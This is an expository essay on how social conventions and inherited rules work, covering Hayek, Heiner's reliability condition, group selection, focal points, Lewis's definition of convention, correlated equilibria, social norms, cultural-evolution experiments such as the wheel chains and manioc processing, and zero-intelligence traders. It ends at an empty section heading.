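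Let *p* be the proportion of cases in which departing from the rule is the right thing to do. Let *r* be the chance that she departs when it is right, and *w* the chance that she departs when it is wrong. Departing rightly brings a gain *g*, and departing wrongly brings a loss *l*, both compared with keeping the rule. Her average gain from using her judgment is *p* × *r* × *g*, and her average loss is (1 − *p*) × *w* × *l*. She should use her judgment only if the gain is larger, which means that

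*r*/*w* > (*l*/*g*) × (1 − *p*)/*p*.

The left side measures how well she can tell exceptions from ordinary cases, and the right side measures how well she needs to. The right side is higher when mistakes do more harm or exceptions are rarer.

Suppose a farmer in the valley is thinking of sowing early when a spring looks mild. Sowing early earns her an extra 10 pounds if no late frost comes and loses her 40 if one does. Only one spring in ten is free of late frost, so *p* is 0.1, and the right side is 40/10 × 0.9/0.1, or 36. She is a good judge of the weather, who recognizes a frost-free spring 80 per cent of the time and mistakes a frosty one for frost-free only 5 per cent of the time. But the left side is then 0.8/0.05, or 16, which is less than 36, so she should keep to the saint's day.

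Over 200 springs, 20 are mild and 180 are frosty. She sows early in 16 of the mild ones, which earns her 160 pounds, and in 9 of the frosty ones, which costs her 360. She ends up 200 pounds worse off than a neighbour who never looks at the sky, even though she was right 16 of the 25 times she sowed early. Acting on hunches that are usually correct can therefore still lose money, because a wrong one can cost more than a right one earns.

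If she mistook only 2 per cent of frosty springs for mild ones, her ratio would be 40, and she would do slightly better by trusting her own judgment. Heiner claimed more broadly that uncertainty makes behaviour more regular. The wider the gap between a person's ability and the difficulty of her decisions, the fewer exceptions she should allow herself, and the easier her behaviour is for others to predict.

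The farmer can benefit from the rule without knowing any of these numbers. If villages that sowed early failed more often, the rule already reflects how rare mild springs are and how much damage a frost does. The formula supports Hayek here because it shows how a rule can lead a person to a right decision she could not have worked out herself.

It also shows how such a rule goes out of date. If the climate warmed until one spring in five was free of frost, the right side would fall to 16, and the farmer would do just as well by her own judgment as by the rule. With any further warming, she should start to make exceptions, but she couldn't learn this from the rule itself. Davidson's forecast for horse-drawn cabs failed in the same way. The condition also doesn't depend on where a rule came from, so someone could satisfy it by keeping a rule she made up last week, if the rule happened to be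 right often enough.

### The dispute over group selection

Each farmer gains by keeping the frost rule, but many rules require people to give something up. Suppose that ten households share an irrigation ditch, and that clearing a stretch of it costs a household 3 pounds' worth of work and adds 1 pound to the harvest of each of the ten. If all ten clear their stretches, each gains 10 and spends 3, leaving 7. If one household doesn't clear its stretch, it still gains 9 and spends nothing, while the other nine are left with 6 each. If nobody clears the ditch, they all get nothing.

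A village that clears its ditch does much better than one that doesn't. But within the village, the household that stays home while the others work does best, and neighbours who copy the most successful household will stay home too. The rule may collapse long before its benefits to the village can make any difference.

In 1986 the economist Viktor Vanberg argued that Hayek had slid from one theory to another. In the first, people adopt practices that benefit them, and the practices spread because others copy them for the same reason. In the second, rules survive because they benefit the group. Vanberg held that the second theory fails to explain why individuals would keep following a rule that benefits the group but harms them. This matters because Hayek wrote that successful practices had often brought no recognizable benefit to the person following them, and had spread because they helped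 the group survive.

Vaughn replies to critics who say that Hayek left individuals out. In her reading, new ways of doing things always come from individuals, who put up with disapproval for trying them, and other individuals decide whether to copy or condemn the innovator. Selection between groups matters because a practice that helps the innovator this year may harm everyone who copies it over the next fifty, and that harm can be seen only in how whole groups fare. This explains well where new rules come from and why their early success is a poor guide to their later effects. But it leaves Vanberg's problem largely unsolved, since the household that stays at home also makes an individual choice that others can copy.

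A better answer comes from the anthropologist Robert Boyd and the ecologist Peter Richerson, who have built mathematical models of how cultures evolve. In their account, something must keep members of each group following its rule before groups can compete. Suppose the ditch-clearing village fines any household that stays at home 4 pounds. That household then ends up with 5 pounds instead of the 7 it would get by working, so it is better off working. In a village with no clearing and no fines, a household that cleared its stretch alone would gain 1 pound and spend 3. Working and not working are therefore both equilibria, each in its own village, because no household gains by changing its behavior alone.

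People in the poorer village can then copy what the richer one does, including its fines. Boyd and Richerson showed in a 2002 paper that a rule that benefits the group can spread quickly this way, without any group having to die out. This works only if people can see how their neighbours live and enough of them change together, because the first household to clear its ditch alone will be worse off. Somebody also has to enforce the fines, although this is a small burden when hardly anyone breaks the rule.

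As Vaughn points out, imitation can also go wrong because it is hard to tell from outside what made someone succeed. The poorer village may copy its neighbours' feast days and ignore the ditch. A group can therefore pick up useless practices along with useful ones, and its members will be able to explain the useful ones no better than the useless ones.

The reply answers Vanberg's objection to group selection, but it changes Hayek's theory. A rule that burdens the people who follow it lasts because it has become a norm, with sanctions that make it worth following, and competition between groups then selects among several such stable arrangements. The rule may well preserve what the group has learned about ditches, but each household follows it because of what it expects its neighbours to do.

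### Does survival make a rule good?

Gray (1982), in *F. A. Hayek and the Rebirth of Classical Liberalism*, argues that Hayek's idea of an order that nobody designed is an explanation and contains no judgment of value. An economist, for example, can explain how a black market arose without approving of it. Gray is answering the common charge that Hayek's ideas require "blind submission to the result of any unplanned social process," a charge that arises easily because a theory in which successful rules spread can sound like praise for whatever rules have spread.

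Hayek's statements partly support this reply. He wrote that the theory of evolution gives no foundation for attempts to turn evolution into a science of what people ought to do. But he also wrote in 1960 that any established social standard probably does something to preserve civilization. This presumption is much weaker than approval, because a rule can lose it by doing badly against the rules of other groups. It still puts the burden of proof on the critic, even though some inefficient conventions last for a very long time.

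Hayek also did not think that people should always obey rules. In the epilogue to the third volume of his trilogy, excerpted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2021), he argued that humans had evolved instincts suited to bands of fifteen to forty hunters and gatherers. Practically every advance since then had required people to repress or violate some of those inborn rules. Most advances had also come from individuals who broke traditional rules. These individuals did not understand that the new ways were better, but the groups that adopted them prospered more than others.

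This is in tension with Heiner's result. The farmer who sows early on a hunch loses money on average, so a prudent farmer won't do it. But if nobody ever sows early, the valley's farmers cannot discover that the frosts have become rarer. Hayek's answer in *The Constitution of Liberty* was that rules should be voluntary where possible. A law that everyone must obey can only change for everyone at once, but a person can break a voluntary rule if she is willing to face her neighbours' disapproval, and others can then see what happens to her.

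Hayek also accepted direct criticism of rules, as long as people judged one rule in the light of the others. Gray traces this restriction to Hayek's theory of the mind. Hayek believed that people perceive the world through categories built up from experience and partly inherited, and that they cannot step outside these to see things as they are. If so, nobody can judge all inherited rules at once. Anyone who criticizes one rule has to take some others for granted, so criticism has to be what Gray calls "immanent", meaning that it comes from within the system.

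Suppose a country's courts hold that people must keep their promises. The courts make a tenant leave on the day she agreed to, but let a landlord ignore his promise to give notice. A critic doesn't need a theory of the whole law to object that the second practice conflicts with the principle behind the first. Hayek discussed cases of this kind in the first volume of the trilogy, when he explained why legislatures sometimes need to correct law that has grown up through custom and precedent. He thought the law between landlords and tenants had suffered because the judges came almost entirely from one side.

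This answers the charge that Hayek approved of whatever survived, since it lets a reformer condemn a rule that has lasted for centuries. But if landlords had also shaped the surrounding rules, those rules might all agree with one another and all be unfair to tenants, and the method would miss it. Checking that a rule fits with the others also doesn't show whether it still works. The villagers could show that sowing after the saint's day agrees with everything else they do, but to find out whether the frosts still come, someone would have to watch the weather or risk some seed by sowing early.

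## Equilibrium theory on conventions as shared expectations

A farmer can check whether the saint's-day rule still works by watching for frost, but a driver choosing a side of the road can only watch other drivers, because neither side is better until people use it. The American economist Thomas Schelling studied problems like the driver's in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), and Lewis built his theory of convention on Schelling's work. Both wanted to explain how people come to expect the same thing of one another when payoffs alone don't determine which choice to make.

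### Focal points

Schelling asked people in New Haven, Connecticut, when and where they would try to meet a friend in New York City on a given day if they had made no plans and couldn't get in touch. Most chose noon at Grand Central Station, where trains from New Haven arrived, though people from elsewhere might have thought of a different place. Any other time and place would have worked just as well if both friends had picked it. Schelling called an option like noon at Grand Central a focal point, meaning that it stands out, so people choose it because they expect others to choose it too.

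In another of Schelling's games, two people each write down "heads" or "tails" and win if they match. According to Sugden's *How inductive inferences can be grounded on salience alone*, substantial majorities choose heads in controlled experiments. If 80 per cent of people choose heads, two strangers will match 68 per cent of the time (64 per cent on heads and 4 per cent on tails), compared with 50 per cent if they each tossed a coin.

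A focal point can also help people whose interests conflict. Schelling asked 40 people to imagine dividing $100 with a partner. Each partner would write down a claim, and if the two claims added up to $100 or less, both would get what they had claimed. Otherwise they would get nothing. Thirty-six people claimed exactly $50. A split of $70 and $30 is also an equilibrium, since someone who is sure her partner will claim $70 can do no better than claim $30, but she has no particular reason to expect him to claim $70. Even a person who cares nothing about fairness should claim $50 if she thinks her partner will.

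Game theorists usually ignored the names of the options and treated heads and tails as interchangeable. Schelling objected that people are right to use the names as clues, because players who pay attention to them do better than players who don't. He argued that players would therefore do worse by following a theory of rational play that ignores the names than by following no theory at all.

The clues help only if both people notice them. Suppose two people have to pick the same square out of four, three of them blue and one red. They will probably both pick the red one. But if one of them is colour-blind and picks at random, they will match only one time in four.

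### Lewis's definition

Lewis defined convention for a group of people who keep facing the same kind of situation. In his Oberlin example, the group is the town's telephone users, the situation is a local call that has gone dead, and the regularity is that the original caller rings back. For Lewis, a regularity is a convention if five things are true of it and are common knowledge in the group:

1. Everyone follows it.
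2. Everyone expects everyone else to follow it.
3. Everyone ranks the possible combinations of actions in roughly the same way.
4. If all the others follow it, everyone wants the last person to follow it too.
5. Some other regularity, incompatible with this one, would also satisfy clause 4.

Lewis later relaxed the definition to allow occasional exceptions. The clause about rankings allows mild conflicts, as when each person would rather the other paid for the call. The behaviour and expectations in the definition reinforce each other. Callers ring back because they expect the other person to wait, and each time they do, people have more reason to expect callers to ring back.

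Clause 4 goes beyond the definition of an equilibrium by requiring each person to want the others to do their parts, as well as wanting to do her own. An Oberlin resident waiting by the telephone wants the caller to ring, because otherwise neither of them can finish the conversation. This is why Lewis thought people would resent anyone who broke a convention.

The last clause makes conventions arbitrary. Eating and sleeping are not conventions, because people have no alternative to them. Lewis wanted all five clauses to be common knowledge, so people who follow a convention must know that an alternative exists. The philosopher Tyler Burge disagreed in 1975. He imagined an isolated society whose members believe, for religious reasons, that theirs is the only possible language. Burge argued that their language is still conventional, because they could have learned a different one with about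 the same effort and used it for the same purposes. If he is right, people can follow a convention without knowing that it is one, much as Hayek thought they could follow a rule without knowing what it was for.

*Convention for One Thought* describes Lewis's account as arguably still the standard one in philosophy, but disputes that a convention needs a group, arguing that a single person can have conventions that help her past and future selves coordinate. For example, someone who always leaves her keys in the same bowl could have chosen a hook instead, but to find them tomorrow she needs to look where she put them today.

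### How precedent creates expectations

To explain why people keep following a convention, Lewis started with two people who face a new problem and can't communicate. Each might pick the option that stands out because she has no better reason to pick another, because she expects the other person to pick it, or because she thinks the other person expects her to. Lewis thought a mixture of these was most likely. Precedent works the same way, because the option that succeeded last time stands out. People tend to repeat it unless they have a strong reason not to, and they expect one another to do the same.

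No two situations are exactly alike, so people have to decide what would count as doing the same thing again. Sugden imagines a newcomer to Oberlin who has made four calls that were cut off. Each time, she rang back and got through. She could conclude that the caller rings back or that *she* rings back. The next time someone else calls her and the line goes dead, she should wait if the first conclusion is right and ring back if the second is.

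Sugden thinks the newcomer should favour the conclusion about callers. A whole town is unlikely to be following a rule about her in particular, and a rule can work between strangers only if it relies on something both know, such as who made the call. She therefore uses general knowledge of how conventions work to decide which one she has come across.

Everything residents have seen so far fits the rule "the caller rings back until the end of this month, and after that the other person does," as well as countless other rules of this kind, but these hardly occur to anyone. Lewis's explanation was that people find some similarities natural and ignore the rest, mostly agree on which ones are natural, and have learned that they agree. Without this agreement, he said, precedents would be completely ambiguous and worthless.

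A convention, such as the one in Oberlin, therefore depends on both a record of what people have done and a shared sense of which past cases resemble the present one. Lewis took this shared sense as a fact about people and did not try to prove that it is rational to have it. He used it to explain how a convention continues, however it started.

### A shorter definition, and a quarrel over driftwood

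Sugden's much shorter 1986 definition calls a convention "any stable equilibrium in a game that has two or more stable equilibria" (quoted by Bessis and colleagues). The word "stable" rules out cases like the two drivers who toss coins. Coin-tossing is an equilibrium, but if slightly more than half of drivers happen to keep left, everyone does better by keeping left, and the coin-tossing soon stops.

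Sugden left out both common knowledge and Lewis's requirement that people want one another to conform. His 1989 article "Spontaneous Order" shows why this matters with an example from a fishing village on the Yorkshire coast. After a high tide, the first person to reach a stretch of shore could gather the driftwood into piles and put two stones on top of each. Other villagers left those piles alone, but anyone could take a pile that was still there two high tides later.

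Two villagers who want the same wood are playing a version of the game of Chicken. Each can yield, which means being willing to share or walk away, or dare, which means insisting on the whole pile. *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (Aumann, 1987) uses the following payoffs for Chicken.

| | Second villager yields | Second villager dares |
|---|---|---|
| **First villager yields** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
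| **First villager dares** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Under the village's practice, the finder dares and the latecomer yields. The finder gets 7 and would get only 6 by yielding. The latecomer gets 2 and would get nothing by daring, because the two would fight. Neither gains by acting differently, so this is an equilibrium. The opposite practice, in which latecomers take the wood and finders give it up, would be an equilibrium too.

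The practice therefore fits Sugden's definition but not Lewis's. The latecomer would prefer the finder to break with the practice and share the wood, since her payoff would rise from 2 to 6. She respects the stones because she expects the finder to insist. Sugden's definition covers many rules of property that Lewis's leaves out, and people can have good reason to keep to such rules while wishing that others wouldn't.

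### Coordinating with a shared signal

The villagers would find it harder to settle the matter if neither knew who had arrived first. Each could decide at random, independently of the other. In the equilibrium where they do this, each yields two thirds of the time. The expected payoff from yielding is then 6 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/3, or 4⅔, and the expected payoff from daring is 7 × 2/3, which is also 4⅔, so neither can do better by changing the odds. But both dare, and therefore fight, one time in nine.

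They could avoid fights by tossing a single coin that both can see, with the first villager daring on heads and the second on tails. Each would then get 7 half the time and 2 the other half, an average of 4.5. This is slightly worse than 4⅔ because they never share the wood.

Robert Aumann, an Israeli-American mathematician, found a better arrangement. Suppose an umpire has three cards with instructions for the two villagers. On one card both yield, on another only the first villager dares, and on the last only the second dares. The umpire draws a card at random and tells each villager what to do, but not what the other has been told. If they both obey, each gets 6, 7 or 2 with equal probability, an average of 5.

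The villagers also have good reason to obey. A villager who hears "dare" knows that the other has heard "yield", because no card assigns "dare" to both. She gets 7 by obeying and would get 6 by yielding. If she hears "yield", the umpire could have drawn either of two cards, and the other villager is equally likely to yield or dare. She then averages (6 + 2)/2, or 4, by obeying and would average (7 + 0)/2, or 3.5, by daring.

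This works only because the umpire tells each villager only their own instruction. If a villager told to yield found out that the other had been told the same, she would dare and get 7 instead of 6. The other could reason the same way, and they might fight. Keynes and Hayek treat ignorance as a problem people have to work around, but these two villagers do better *because* neither knows exactly what the other will do.

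Aumann called an arrangement like this a correlated equilibrium. Each person receives a signal, and nobody can gain by departing from what her signal suggests as long as the others follow theirs. *‘Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies’* (Forges and Ray, 2024) describes a device from Aumann's original 1974 paper that picks A, B or C at random. One player learns only whether it picked A, and the other only whether it picked C. In Chicken, the first player could dare on A and yield otherwise, and the second could dare on C and yield otherwise. They would get the same average of 5 without an umpire giving them instructions.

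Traffic lights work similarly, although a driver with a green light can be fairly sure that the other driver has a red one. The driftwood practice is also a correlated equilibrium, with the order of arrival as the signal. The philosophers Brian Skyrms and Peter Vanderschraaf have argued that conventions in general are best understood as correlated equilibria.

Aumann also proved that people can reach a correlated equilibrium without setting out to find one, if they each choose whatever is best for them given what they believe and it is common knowledge that they all do so. They must also have a common prior, which means that the probabilities they assign differ only because their information differs. Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, points out that this last assumption is controversial. Under it, two people who have seen all the same evidence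 cannot disagree about what a stranger is likely to do.

The theorem doesn't explain which correlated equilibrium people will reach, and there are usually many. In Chicken, the umpire's cards produce one, the coin toss produces another, and a coin that comes up heads 60 per cent of the time produces a third.

### Norms as signals

In *The Bounds of Reason* (2009), the economist Herbert Gintis proposed that social norms fill this gap, and compared a norm to a choreographer who gives each dancer a part. People who grow up with the same norms learn which signals to look for and how to respond to them, and they form similar beliefs about what others will do. Gintis used this to explain where Aumann's common prior might come from. He also thought that people are morally inclined to follow norms, and so will often follow one even when they lose something by it.

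Experiments give Gintis's view only partial support. In their review, Forges and Ray find that the vast majority of subjects follow a mediator's recommendations, but that it is hard to establish why. The subjects may have worked out that obeying is in their interest, as in the game with the cards, or they may simply have been willing to do as they were told. Gintis's view needs the second motive for cases in which obeying isn't in a person's interest.

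The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri gave a more precise account of those cases in *The Grammar of Society* (2006). Lucchini applies it to Hayek in *The Role of Social Norms in the Emergence of a Spontaneous Order*. Bicchieri argued that a social norm exists when enough people know of a rule and would prefer to follow it if they believed both that enough others follow it (an empirical expectation) and that enough others think they *ought* to follow it (a normative expectation). Some people also need to expect punishment, but others follow the norm because they feel obliged to do what people expect of them.

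In an example of Sugden's, two academics swap houses for a sabbatical. Each can look after the other's house or leave it in a mess. Suppose that they get 2 each if both take care and 1 each if neither does. If only one takes care, that person gets 0 and the other gets 3. Whatever one of them does, the other gains 1 by being careless, so the only equilibrium is for both to be careless. A convention can't help, because there is no other equilibrium for them to settle on.

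Now suppose each academic would feel bad about leaving a mess for someone who had looked after her house and expected the same in return, and that feeling bad is equivalent to losing 2. Being careless towards a careful partner now gives her 1 instead of 3, so she is better off being careful, which gives her 2. If her partner is careless, she is still better off being careless too, which gives her 1. There are now two equilibria, one where both are careful and one where both are careless. The norm has turned a conflict of interest into a coordination problem, in which what each of them does depends on what she expects the other to do. Sugden pointed out that if they swapped houses every summer, the threat of finding her own house in a mess the next year might be enough to keep each of them careful.

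In Bicchieri's account, a person need not morally approve of a norm to follow it. Someone may think it silly to send a thank-you note after a dinner party and still send one because she believes her hosts expect it.

When the two kinds of expectation conflict, what people think others do seems to influence them more than what they think others approve of. Lucchini cites a 2009 experiment in which Bicchieri and Erte Xiao used the dictator game, where one person decides how to share a sum of money with another who has no say. What the deciders believed others had chosen predicted their own choices, while what they believed others thought right had no significant effect. This is a difficulty for the view that people follow norms mainly because of what others think they ought to do. Under an established norm, however, the two expectations usually agree, which makes it hard to tell which one people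 are responding to.

### What the game theorists owe to Hume, Hayek and Keynes

Lewis acknowledged his debt to Hume, who had described two men in a rowing boat keeping their strokes together without having promised to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Lewis with the first explicit analysis of common knowledge, but notes that Hume had already argued that people can't coordinate unless they know what to expect of one another.

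The debt to Hayek is clearest in *The Economic Theory of Social Institutions* (1981) by the economist Andrew Schotter. Schotter wanted to explain how institutions could arise without anyone designing them, so he adapted Lewis's definition. In his version, everyone follows the regularity and expects everyone else to, and one of two conditions holds. Either the situation is a coordination problem, in which each person wants to conform if the others do, or people know that if someone departs from the regularity, others will too, leaving everyone worse off. The academics who swap houses every summer satisfy the second condition.

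Schotter thought that institutions provide information that prices don't. The manager in Hayek's example can learn from the price of tin that he should switch to glass jars. He can't learn from the price of jars whether the glassmaker will deliver them on the agreed day, but he may be able to rely on the established practice of the trade.

Sugden took the title of "Spontaneous Order" from Hayek's term for an order that nobody planned, and the driftwood practice is an example. Lucchini notes that Bicchieri also wrote that many norms arise from human action but not human design, which is close to the phrase Hayek borrowed from Ferguson.

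Hayek often explained why a rule lasted by what it did for the group. Schotter and Sugden explained it by what each person gains from following the rule when others do, so their theory avoids the difficulty that Vanberg found in Hayek's. But their explanation does not require the rule to contain anything earlier generations had learned. The villagers respect the two stones because they expect one another to, and marking the piles with seaweed would have worked for the same reason.

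Bessis and colleagues find few, if any, references to Keynes in game theorists' work on conventions. This is surprising, because his beauty contest depends on the same layers of expectation that Lewis later described. But Lewis's players are uncertain only about one another, so a convention can remove their uncertainty completely. It could not do this for Keynes's investor in a copper mine, who is uncertain about more than other people's behavior.

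### Why repeat what worked last time?

The philosopher Margaret Gilbert argued in 1990 that precedent gives perfectly rational people no reason to repeat it. Suppose two such drivers met on a narrow road yesterday and both kept left. When they meet again today, yesterday's meeting hasn't changed the payoffs. If each knows only that the other is rational, neither can infer from yesterday what the other will do today, because rationality doesn't require people to do what they did before. Bessis and colleagues agree. Economists usually assume that a rational person looks only at future consequences, and these would be equally good whether both drivers kept left or both kept right.

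Lewis could reply that real people tend to repeat what worked, and that even a weak tendency may be enough. Suppose one driver in ten keeps left out of habit and the others have no idea what to do, so half of them keep left. Then 55 per cent of drivers keep left. Anyone who works this out should keep left too, so once all the others have worked it out, everyone keeps left.

A weak tendency to repeat past choices helps less when a mistake can lead to a large loss. In Lewis's game with a possible loss of 26, a player should choose the option that is better for both only if she is more than 90 per cent sure that her partner will choose it too. If partners either repeat last time's choice out of habit or pick at random, she should rely on the habit only if more than 80 per cent of people have it.

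Robin Cubitt and Robert Sugden developed the reply from habit in *Common Knowledge, Salience and Convention* (2003), a reconstruction of Lewis's game theory. Later theorists generally took common knowledge as given, but Lewis had explained how people could arrive at it by reasoning from what they observe. Suppose Ann and Ben have both lived in Oberlin for years and seen callers ring back hundreds of times. Ann has reason to expect Ben to follow the practice. If she also has reason to believe that Ben has seen much the same and draws the same conclusions from it, she can infer from their shared experience that he expects her to follow it, that he knows she expects it of him, and so on.

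This depends on Ann and Ben drawing the same conclusions from the same evidence. If Ben thought that the older person rings back, and every caller he had dealt with happened to be older, his record would fit his rule as well as it fits Ann's. They would find out they disagreed only when a younger person called an older one. Sugden argues that theories in which people learn conventions from experience nearly always assume that people have already coordinated on how to learn. Two parties who noticed different similarities, as a person and a language model might, could study the same history and still fail to coordinate.

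The economist Michael Bacharach offered another reply, based on what he called team reasoning. A person who reasons as a member of a team asks "What should we do?" before asking what she should do herself. She looks for the rule that would be best if everyone on the team followed it, and then does her part.

Suppose two friends have ten cafés to choose from and met at one of them last week. They are certain to meet if both follow the rule "go where we met last week", but have only one chance in nine if both follow the rule "go somewhere else". Two friends who reason as a team should therefore go back to the same café, even if neither is in the habit of repeating things. The same reasoning favours the red square among three blue ones, since "pick the red one" identifies a single square, while "pick a blue one" leaves three to choose from.

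Team reasoning is less help to the drivers. Because the road has only two sides, "keep to the side we didn't use yesterday" identifies one as clearly as "keep to the side we used" does, and either rule would prevent a crash. The drivers still need something like habit to choose between the rules. They also need to believe that they are both reasoning as a team. If either doubts this, she has to go back to predicting what the other will do. Bacharach treated people's tendency to think of themselves as members of a group as a fact of psychology, so his reply, like Lewis's, doesn't rest on rationality alone.

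Gilbert is therefore right that perfectly rational strangers who knew nothing else about each other could not rely on precedent. But the theory can still explain what people do, as long as it includes the habits and perceptions they share. Many economists have gone further and dropped the assumption of perfect rationality. They study how conventions spread using evolutionary models, in which people simply respond to what others have done.

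Gilbert concluded instead that people who have a convention have jointly accepted a principle about how to act, and regard themselves as "we". Their joint acceptance gives each of them a reason to follow the principle and to hold the others to it. This theory fits two travelling companions who have made it clear that they will keep track of each other. It fits less well when two drivers from different towns approach the same crossroads, because they have never accepted anything together and have only their expectations to go on. In later work, Gilbert granted that Lewis's account may handle some cases well, but maintained that hers explains others he had overlooked.

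## Does a convention hold knowledge of the world or only of other people?

A driver choosing a side of the road needs to know only what other drivers will do. Other practices are harder to judge because they may also hold knowledge of the world. A village may soak a root for three days because its neighbours do, and the soaking may also remove a poison.

Hayek's view implies that practices like this should become better suited to the world over time, even if the people who follow them never learn why they work. Keynes's view of investors implies that people can agree closely and all be wrong for years without anything correcting them. Equilibrium theorists predict only that a practice will last while nobody gains by abandoning it alone. That can be true of a life-saving practice or a useless one, so their theory doesn't explain why some practices reflect much more knowledge of the world than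 others.

### Improving a wheel without understanding it

In 2019 Maxime Derex and three colleagues, including Robert Boyd, tested whether a group can improve a device that its members don't understand. The device was a wheel that rolled down a sloping track one metre long. Students could slide a weight along each of its four spokes. They worked in fourteen chains of five. Each student had five attempts to make the wheel roll faster, and the next student in the chain saw the last two settings and their speeds before starting. After their attempts, each student predicted which wheel would be faster in each of ten pairs.

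The first students' final wheels took about 29 seconds to cover the metre, and the fifth students' took about 25. The fastest possible wheel took about 23, so the chains had closed roughly 70 per cent of the gap in speed. But the first students averaged 4.6 out of 10 on the test, and the fifth students averaged 4.5.

The wheel's speed depended on how close the weights were to the axle and where its centre of mass was at the start. In another fourteen chains, students also passed on a written theory of how the wheel worked. Only six of the 56 students who inherited a theory got one that covered both factors. Those who inherited a theory about one factor understood that factor better and the other worse, because they mostly built wheels that fitted the theory. Chains that passed on theories improved no faster than chains that passed on only settings.

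François Osiurak and colleagues in Lyon suspected that the test was at fault. *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel* reports that each question also offered the answer "no difference", which was always wrong. Students who assumed that all three answers were right equally often might have chosen it a third of the time and lost marks for that reason alone. The team rebuilt the wheel, wrote new tests without that answer, and found that understanding rose along with speed.

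Högberg, Lombard and colleagues ran the experiment a third time, with 90 people in Gothenburg (*Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, 2024). The wheels again got faster. Test scores rose only slightly, and people who scored well did not build faster wheels. But the theories people wrote improved over the first four generations, and better theories were associated with faster wheels. Högberg and colleagues conclude that the test measured the wrong skill, since participants had practised building wheels but were tested on comparing pictures of them.

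These results weaken the claim that understanding played no part. They weaken Hayek's argument less, because it needs only the claim that a practice can contain more than its followers can explain. The fifth student in a chain started from settings that twenty earlier attempts had helped to refine, regardless of what she believed about how the device worked. In *Technical reasoning alone does not take humans this far*, a reply to an article by Osiurak and Emanuelle Reynaud, Derex and Boyd agree that people reason about devices in complex ways, but argue that the article neglects how much time and energy people would need to acquire skills without learning from others.

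A more serious limitation of the experiment as a test of conventions is that matching other students' settings did not in itself make a wheel roll faster, so the settings were closer to a rule than a convention. Each student also found out how good her wheel was within half a minute, much sooner than most people learn whether a tradition works.

### Poisonous roots and forbidden fish

Bitter varieties of manioc, a starchy root also called cassava, contain cyanide. A badly prepared meal can cause violent sickness, and small amounts of cyanide eaten over many years can cause goitre and paralysis in the legs. In a passage in the University of Notre Dame's *How should people approach traditions?*, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich describes how the Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon prepare manioc. They scrape, grate and wash the roots to separate the liquid, starch and fibre. They boil the liquid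 into a drink, but leave the starch and fibre to stand for two more days.

Henrich thinks the wait is hard to explain unless people trust tradition more than their own judgment. By that stage the bitterness has gone, and the remaining cyanide would do harm only after years. People who always wait rarely see that harm, so they are unlikely to discover what the wait prevents. According to the BBC's *How do people learn to cook a poisonous plant safely?*, people who follow the procedure explain it by saying it is their culture.

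Mercier and Morin, in *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*, asked Darna Dufour, who had measured the cyanide at each stage, whether the wait simply makes the bread taste better. She replied that it does, because the dough ferments and the bread becomes more like sourdough, which people prefer. The steps that take hard work have the obvious benefits of removing the bitterness and preventing immediate sickness, while the wait takes time but little effort. Mercier and Morin accept that the Tukanoans may like this bread only because they grew up with it, and suggest offering both kinds to people from other cultures.

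On either explanation, the practice removes a poison that the people following it cannot detect. But if they are guided by taste, the practice protects them only as long as the tastier bread is also the safer one. They could switch to a quicker method that produced the same flavour but left more cyanide behind, and they would have no reason to suspect a problem.

The BBC reports that manioc reached Africa only in the seventeenth century, without the South American instructions for processing it, and that people there still sometimes take shortcuts and poison themselves. Some people take these shortcuts knowingly. The Swedish physician Hans Rosling traced a 1981 outbreak of paralysis in Mozambique to under-processed manioc. The farmers knew it needed three days of processing, but after a terrible harvest they had sold all their processed manioc and were too hungry to wait.

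Food taboos support Hayek's view more strongly in some places than in others. Henrich and Henrich (2010), in *The evolution of cultural adaptations*, studied taboos in Fiji on what pregnant and breastfeeding women may eat from the sea. The taboos target the most toxic species and reduce a woman's chance of fish poisoning by 30 per cent during pregnancy and 60 per cent while breastfeeding. Some women said that eating shark would give the baby rough skin. Like the villagers who credited the saint, they were wrong about the reason, but the taboo still protected them.

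By contrast, *Food taboo practices among pregnant women in Deder town, Eastern Ethiopia, 2024* cites studies in Asia and Africa that found taboos against milk, eggs, fruit, nuts and vegetables during pregnancy. These taboos contribute to undernutrition in mothers and their unborn children. A woman who inherits a taboo can't tell from the taboo alone whether it will protect or harm her.

One possible reason for the difference is how easily people can see the results. Fish poisoning usually begins within a day of the meal, so people can often work out which fish caused it. Undernutrition develops slowly and has many other causes. The taboos also differ in other ways, so the comparison can't confirm this explanation, but it is a reason not to treat the Fijian case as typical.

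### Traders who bid at random

Hayek also thought that markets use knowledge that no single trader has. In 1993 the economists Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder tested how clever the traders need to be by replacing them with computer programs that named prices at random. Each buying program had a value for the goods, and each selling program had a cost. The programs had no memory and did not try to make a profit, but they could not bid above their values or accept less than their costs. On average they achieved about 99 per cent of the possible gains from trade, roughly as much as human traders did in the same markets. Without this limit they did much worse, because many traded at a loss.

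Suppose one buyer values a unit at 100 and another at 60, while one seller has a cost of 40 and another a cost of 80. The best result is a trade between the buyer at 100 and the seller at 40, which creates a gain of 60. If the buyer at 60 reaches the cheaper seller first, that trade gains only 20, and a trade between the other two brings the total to only 40. But the buyer at 100 can bid above 60 and the other buyer can't, so it is more likely to get the cheaper unit. The limit on bids lets each program's value or cost affect the result, even though the program makes no clever use of it.

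In 1997 the computer scientists Dave Cliff and Janet Bruten objected that random traders reach the right price only in favourable conditions. Suppose twenty sellers each have one unit that cost them 50, and ten buyers each want one unit and value it at 100. Half the sellers will have no buyer, so sellers who wanted a profit would undercut one another until the price was close to 50. Random sellers don't react to unsold goods, and will trade at prices scattered between 50 and 100. If every buyer gets a unit, the market still achieves all possible gains from trade, but nobody could learn from its prices that there were more sellers than buyers.

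This matters in Hayek's tin example, where the manager of the food company relies on the price. Cliff and Bruten found that prices came much closer to the right level when programs adjusted the profit they asked for in response to recent bids and trades. The rules of a market can therefore do much to match buyers with sellers, but its prices are more informative when traders learn from recent trading.

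Each buyer in these markets already knew what a unit was worth to it, but Keynes's investor does not know what a railway will earn. Butos (2003), in *Knowledge Questions*, calls this problem the "Keynes challenge". He interprets Keynes as claiming that financial markets fail to produce the relevant knowledge, which is a deeper problem than failing to pass it on.

### Forecasters who agreed on the wrong price

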